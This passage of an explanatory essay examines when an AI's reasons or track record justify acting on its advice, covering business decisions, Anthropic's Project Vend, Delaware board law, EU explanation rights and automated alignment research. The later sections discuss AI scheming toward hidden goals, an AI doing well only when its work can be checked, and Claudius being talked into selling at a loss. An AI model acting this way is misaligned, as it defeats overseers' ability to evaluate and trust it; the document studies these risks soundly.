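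So the rival explanation seems right about giving up and wrong about profit. But the evidence on profit comes from one trial of moderate size, and the account of how theory helped is a conjecture based on patterns in the data. The AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics experiments, includes another trial that compares theory with testing. Its designers expected both approaches to help, and they expected the theory group to be slower and more selective about changing course. In Tanzania, however, the theory group made changes more often.

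Theories have drawbacks too. Working one out takes time and effort, and Agarwal and colleagues note that people may find it hard to give up a theory once they have it. The entrepreneurs in these trials had some protection because the courses made them test their theories, but a manager who gets a theory from an AI may never test it.

### Asking "why?" so that the answer can fail

The consultants and the entrepreneurs both looked for reasons, but the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify a conclusion it had already given, so it could select whatever supported that conclusion. The entrepreneurs had to state their reasons before they saw the evidence, and to say what would count against those reasons.

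A manager can question an AI in the second way. Suppose an AI recommends that a clothing company invest in its children's brand because the brand is so popular that sales have grown by 20%. If the manager asks whether it is sure, it can add that parents are loyal customers and that the market for children's clothes is expanding. It would be better to ask what else could explain the growth, and how the figures would differ if that were the real reason. The company may simply have opened more shops. In that case, sales per shop should be about the same, whereas they should have risen if the brand had become more popular.

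Suppose an AI's explanation for a 20% rise in sales is that the brand became more popular. The manager can check this against sales per shop. If sales rose from $10 million to $12 million while the number of shops rose from 50 to 60, sales per shop were $200,000 in both years, so these figures don't support the explanation. A manager who checked only the 20% figure would have found it correct and missed the problem.

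This works because the manager has to check the answer against the accounts, which the AI did not write. If the manager pastes the new figures into the same conversation, the AI may reply that sales per shop would have fallen if the brand had not become more popular. That could be true, since new shops often take customers from old ones. But it is a new claim and needs its own test, perhaps comparing old shops that have a new one nearby with old shops that don't. If the AI meets every objection with another claim and the manager tests none of them, the recommendation will sound better after each round without any new evidence.

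It also helps to decide in advance what result would settle the matter. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, entrepreneurs in one of the scientific courses learned to set clear thresholds for whether a test supports a prediction. Before asking the AI anything, the clothing company's manager could write down that the brand gets the money only if sales per shop have grown by at least 5%. The AI might still give a good argument for an exception, but the manager would know that it was an exception.

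## Is a good track record enough to act on?

An AI's track record, meaning how often its past recommendations turned out right, can be good grounds for following the next one. People rely on many things this way. Few passengers could explain why a plane stays in the air, but they board because planes nearly always land safely. A company that has followed an AI's advice hundreds of times and done well may likewise see little point in asking for reasons.

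### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have kept prescribing some drugs simply because patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than fifty years, and how it does so is still uncertain.

Doctors have also made mistakes by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers had good theoretical reasons to think that large doses of beta-carotene would protect people against cancer, but the people who took it got cancer more often than those who didn't.

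Some philosophers conclude that where knowledge of causes is patchy, people should not choose an AI they can understand over a more accurate one. If an AI misses fewer tumours than doctors, using it will save lives even if nobody knows how it finds them. Aristotle might have partly agreed, despite the importance he gave to causes. He observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with only theory, and he warned against demanding reasons equally in every subject.

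A related argument is that people who demand interpretable AI usually want something else, which they could get more directly. For example, someone may want to understand a lender's algorithm to find out whether it discriminates against women. The lender could instead run each application through it twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes.

Direct tests of this kind work well for people who already know what to worry about. In a well-known case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was accurate, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

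Defenders of opaque systems say people should test a system separately for each use. This is good advice, but it depends on someone noticing that the use has changed. A doctor who knows only that the network is accurate may not notice that predicting deaths under normal care is different from deciding who needs care. Knowing why the asthmatic patients survived makes the difference obvious.

### What reliability justifies

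Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff could trust an AI that calculates chemotherapy doses even if they cannot follow its calculations.

A history of successful use is one of four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Developers can also compare its results with known solutions and experiments, and check that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model. The fourth kind is the judgement of experts in the field.

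Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation of the algorithm could replace evidence of its reliability. If a second program explains how the algorithm works, people need a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. An explanation can even make a bad algorithm look better. *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Access to its inner workings might seem to justify believing its classifications, even though evidence about its reliability would show that nobody should believe them.

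However, Durán and Jongsma say that reliable results are "necessary but not sufficient" to justify acting. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and a more reliable one would not settle how much of each risk is acceptable.

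Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see grounds for fear. They begin their reply with this gap between justified belief and justified action. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) rightly claims only that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons", which further information can outweigh, to use a result when they decide what to do.

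It can also be hard to tell which of two sources is more reliable. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, and we want to follow whichever is right more often. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer may depend on the level at which people compare them. An AI might be more accurate than doctors in general but less accurate than this doctor, or better with adults and worse with children. All of these comparisons apply to the same patient, so someone has to decide which one matters. Knowing why the AI does badly with children would help them decide.

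### From a vending machine to a merger

A track record is most informative when it covers many similar cases, when people find out quickly whether each decision was right, and when circumstances stay much the same. A small shop comes close to meeting all three conditions.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius because it made too many mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

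In a second phase, Anthropic used more capable models, gave Claudius better tools, such as customer-tracking software, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks became rare as the phase went on. According to The Decoder, people could still manipulate Claudius, and it continued to run into legal problems.

Nobody needs to know why Claudius stocks one drink and not another. If the drink doesn't sell, the shop loses a few dollars and the loss appears in the accounts within days. The same is true of most of Claudius's decisions, so Anthropic could find faults, make changes and see whether profits improved.

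But this track record comes from shops in the offices of an AI company, where the customers were its employees. In September 2026, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reported that an AI was running an entire shop in the city at a loss, although its staff were happy. The two projects differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it would have been too hasty to conclude from the office shops that AI was ready to run a high-street one. Anthropic also kept changing the models and tools, so some of the track record comes from a system that no longer exists.

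Larger business decisions are much further from these conditions.

| | Restocking a small shop | A merger | A ten-year strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Hundreds | A few, all different | Almost none |
| Time until the result is clear | Days or weeks | Years | A decade |
| Conditions in the meantime | Mostly the same | Markets and rivals change | So do technology and the AI itself |
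| Cost of a mistake | A few dollars | A large part of the company | Perhaps the company |

A track record is much stronger evidence when it covers more cases. If an AI has given 30 recommendations and all of them were right, it is probably right more than 90% of the time, because an AI that was right 90% of the time would have only a 4% chance of such a run. Five correct merger recommendations in a row are weaker evidence, because an AI that was right just 55% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting them all right. Both figures assume that the results were independent, but five mergers during an economic boom may all have succeeded because of the boom.

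A company could get more cases by pooling results with other firms, but it would still have to wait ten years to see how ten-year strategies turned out, and by then it would be using a different AI. Whether a business strategy made money is easy to measure in the end, but results are few and arrive slowly. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this also makes it hard to train AI on such tasks.

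A success rate also doesn't measure how much the failures cost. If 99 decisions each earn a company $10,000 and the hundredth loses $2 million, the AI was right 99% of the time, but the company has lost about $1 million overall. A track record made up mostly of small decisions is weak evidence of how an AI handles large ones.

Companies can partly avoid these problems by asking for predictions they can check sooner. An AI that recommends a new depot could predict the number of orders in each of the first three months, the cost of drivers and the number of customers who will come back. A year of such predictions from several depots would be a useful track record. But it would not show whether the AI can predict what a rival will do in year six, so the owner would still need an argument to examine for that part of the strategy.

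### What directors have to know

Managers also have to answer to others for their decisions. The best-known American rules on this come from Delaware, where many large companies are registered. Its courts usually don't second-guess a business decision, even one that turns out badly, as long as the directors acted in good faith and informed themselves first.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, shows what can happen when directors don't inform themselves. In September 1980 the board of Trans Union, which leased railway wagons, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. The shares had been trading at about $37, so the price looked generous. But the directors decided in a two-hour meeting, relying mostly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no written valuation and had not read the merger agreement.

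The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had no adequate way of knowing whether $55 was too low. It did not have to find that the price was too low. A dissenting judge stressed the directors' experience and knowledge of the company. For the majority, their good track record could not make up for what they had failed to find out about this sale.

Directors don't have to do all the analysis themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The court in *Van Gorkom* said that this covers "good faith, not blind, reliance". It decided that Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report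 the directors could rely on, because he didn't know the essential terms of the agreement.

An AI's track record in similar decisions could help directors show that they chose their source carefully. Success at restocking shops would do little to justify relying on the same AI about a merger. The directors would also have to ask obvious questions, such as how the AI arrived at the price and what it assumed about future profits. Section 141(e) refers to advice from a "person", so it is unclear whether an AI's report would qualify unless an officer or outside adviser presented it and took responsibility for it.

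The threat of personal liability is weaker than *Van Gorkom* suggests. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and many companies do. But the case still influences how boards make decisions, and few directors would want to tell shareholders that they sold the company because the AI is usually right.

### What people can ask about decisions that affect them

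Directors choose whether to rely on an AI, but the people it assesses often have no say. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-203/22) that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result.

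The court said that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as easy to understand. The court's suggestion also resembles the contrastive questions people ask about plans. For example, if the woman learns that she would have passed without a certain unpaid bill, and the bill belongs to someone else, she can have the mistake corrected.

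The lender's track record would not help her do this. If the credit check is correct for 95% of applicants, the phone company may have good reason to use it. But she wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish her from any other applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, for instance in hiring, education or lending, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If those affected think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main requirements for these systems to 2 December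 2027, so people may find the right difficult to use before then.

### When an AI plans how to align its successors

AI companies increasingly want AI to work out how to make more capable AI safe, and this is the task for which a track record is hardest to get. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next one and estimate the chance that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring, the new AI does the same work on its successor.

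Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating such work. People can examine the output, for example by reading a string theory textbook and checking its claims, or they can examine the process that produced it, for example by considering the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed the book. Someone who knows no physics can do only the second.

Most real judgements combine the two. The police may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could easily make it up. Similarly, a manager who checks an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee deliberately hid.

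A track record is evidence about the process that produces an AI's outputs. People collect it from outputs they can check and use it to judge outputs they can't, so it helps only if the AI works equally well on both. Carlsmith suggests testing this by training an AI on easy physics problems and seeing whether it also solves harder ones that researchers can still check. If it does, they have some evidence that it can solve problems too hard for them to check. But the test fails if the AI deliberately does well only when people can check its work.

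Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or mathematics, and thinks it could then produce better ways to check the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives some grounds for this hope. They had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or flattering them. The agents could see their scores on several tests, but the researchers hid one more. For all ten behaviours, the agents' best-scoring method also improved the model's score on the hidden test.

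Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal in all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the hidden test is still a real check on the output, and people could see that a method worked without understanding how the agents came up with it.

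Bowkis and colleagues consider research for which no such test exists. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to seize control to see whether it would. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. If people judge this badly, training an AI on their approval may again reward it for sounding right, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

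They also warn that people may combine good evidence badly. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore miss it, the overall chance is just over 10%, about a hundred times higher. People could report each test accurately and still be far too confident in the conclusion. AI researchers that share training are especially likely to share assumptions.

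Scientists have made mistakes like this before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay did little harm, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing the AI.

A long series of successful projects like those of Chen and colleagues would therefore be a good track record at reducing measurable bad behaviour. It would be much weaker evidence that an AI can judge whether its successor is safe, just as profits from vending machines are weak evidence of skill at handling mergers.

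### Can people delegate work they can't judge?

Some sceptics think the main obstacle is the people who delegate. A client who knows nothing about a subject may hire the wrong expert, ask for something impossible or misunderstand the answer. An expert who wants to please the client can also hide the problems. Worst of all, the client may not notice a failure, and so can't learn from it. On this view, a more expert AI won't help much, because the client still has to recognise which AI, or which of its answers, is expert.

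*Automation collapse* reaches a similar conclusion about leaving the research to AI. To be confident in the result, people must either understand afterwards what the AI did or have good reason to trust the whole system that did it. But if they already know how to build a highly capable system they can trust, they have solved much of the problem they wanted the AI to solve.

One reply is that people often recognise a good idea that they could not have had themselves. If they couldn't recognise such ideas, a person who solved alignment without AI would be unable to convince anyone either. Another reply is that the sceptics' argument also applies to human researchers. If people know too little to tell good alignment research from bad, they will have the same problem without AI.

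The second reply is only partly right. As Carlsmith points out, people who evaluate a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may not have such evidence about an AI, so they would have to examine its work more closely to be equally confident.

Defenders of delegation also point out that non-experts work with experts all the time. Patients mostly do well with surgeons whose technique they can't judge, but they have a lot of help. Other surgeons can judge the technique, examiners have tested the surgeon's knowledge, and hospitals know how many earlier patients recovered. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so there is no comparable track record for that task.

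The sceptics advise people to learn more about alignment, and at least one defender of delegation agrees that researchers should work on the problem now so that they can judge AI's work later. This seems the most sensible conclusion. Even partial knowledge helps a client ask better questions and notice some failures, so the sceptics' argument supports delegating less of the work that people understand least, but not refusing to delegate at all.

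### How well aligned does an adviser have to be?

People regularly delegate to others who don't fully share their aims. A financial adviser may charge more than a client would like and still leave the client better off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) use decision theory to work out when such delegation is reasonable. They consider how accurate the adviser's beliefs are, how closely the adviser's aims match the client's, and the adviser's "reach", meaning the options available to the adviser.

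One of their examples shows how reach can matter. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two more. Each will face one of their boxes at random and can open it or leave it. They have the same information, and both want as much money as possible.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who may face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$6, $3, $9 | $2 | Both |
| 2 | −$8, −$4, $12 | $0 | Both |
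| 3 | −$10, $2, $3 | −$1.67 | Both |
| 4 | $1, $2, $3, $4 | $2.50 | Bob |
| 5 | $5 | $5 | Bob |

Neither of them would open box 3, so Alice makes $0.67 on average by herself and Bob makes $1.90. If he acts for her and keeps $1, she still gets $0.90, so she does better by delegating even though their interests conflict over the fee. If the extra boxes he can open had contained traps he couldn't recognise, his ability to open them would have made delegating worse.

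Accuracy can also make up for different aims, but by less than another example from Herrmann and colleagues suggests. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box, but he weighs gains and losses differently from Alice. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide for her. In terms of money, this is wrong, because his choices would earn her only about $10 on average before the fee. Even if he shared her aims, his information would be worth only about $29. She should delegate if he charges $5, so the general point still holds, but the error shows how easily a formal argument for delegation can go wrong.

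These decisions are all of a single known kind. Herrmann and colleagues also ask when a client should be willing to let an adviser make any decision, whatever its kind. If the two have the same aims, the client must totally trust the adviser's beliefs: whenever the client learns that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the client must come to expect at least that amount too. A shop owner would have to do this for sales, rents, the weather and everything else that might affect a decision.

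The condition is even stricter if the client and the adviser may have different aims. Once the client knew what the adviser believed and wanted, the client would have to rank every pair of possible actions in the same order as the adviser does, which few people could say even of their closest friend.

Running a vending machine is far from this extreme. Claudius could set prices and choose stock, but its owners could limit its spending and close the shop if it went wrong. The agents that Chen and colleagues used also had a narrow job, since a separate program scored every method and rejected those that damaged a model's general abilities.

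Asking an AI to align its successor, and then accepting its word that it has succeeded, comes much closer to letting it make any decision. The successor might advise governments, run companies and design the AI that replaces it, so an error in its aims could affect all of those decisions. The theory sets a very high standard for delegation that broad, but gives no method for checking whether an AI meets it. Someone still has to estimate the AI's accuracy and how closely its aims match people's, which the owners of a vending machine run by an AI can judge fairly well from last month's accounts.
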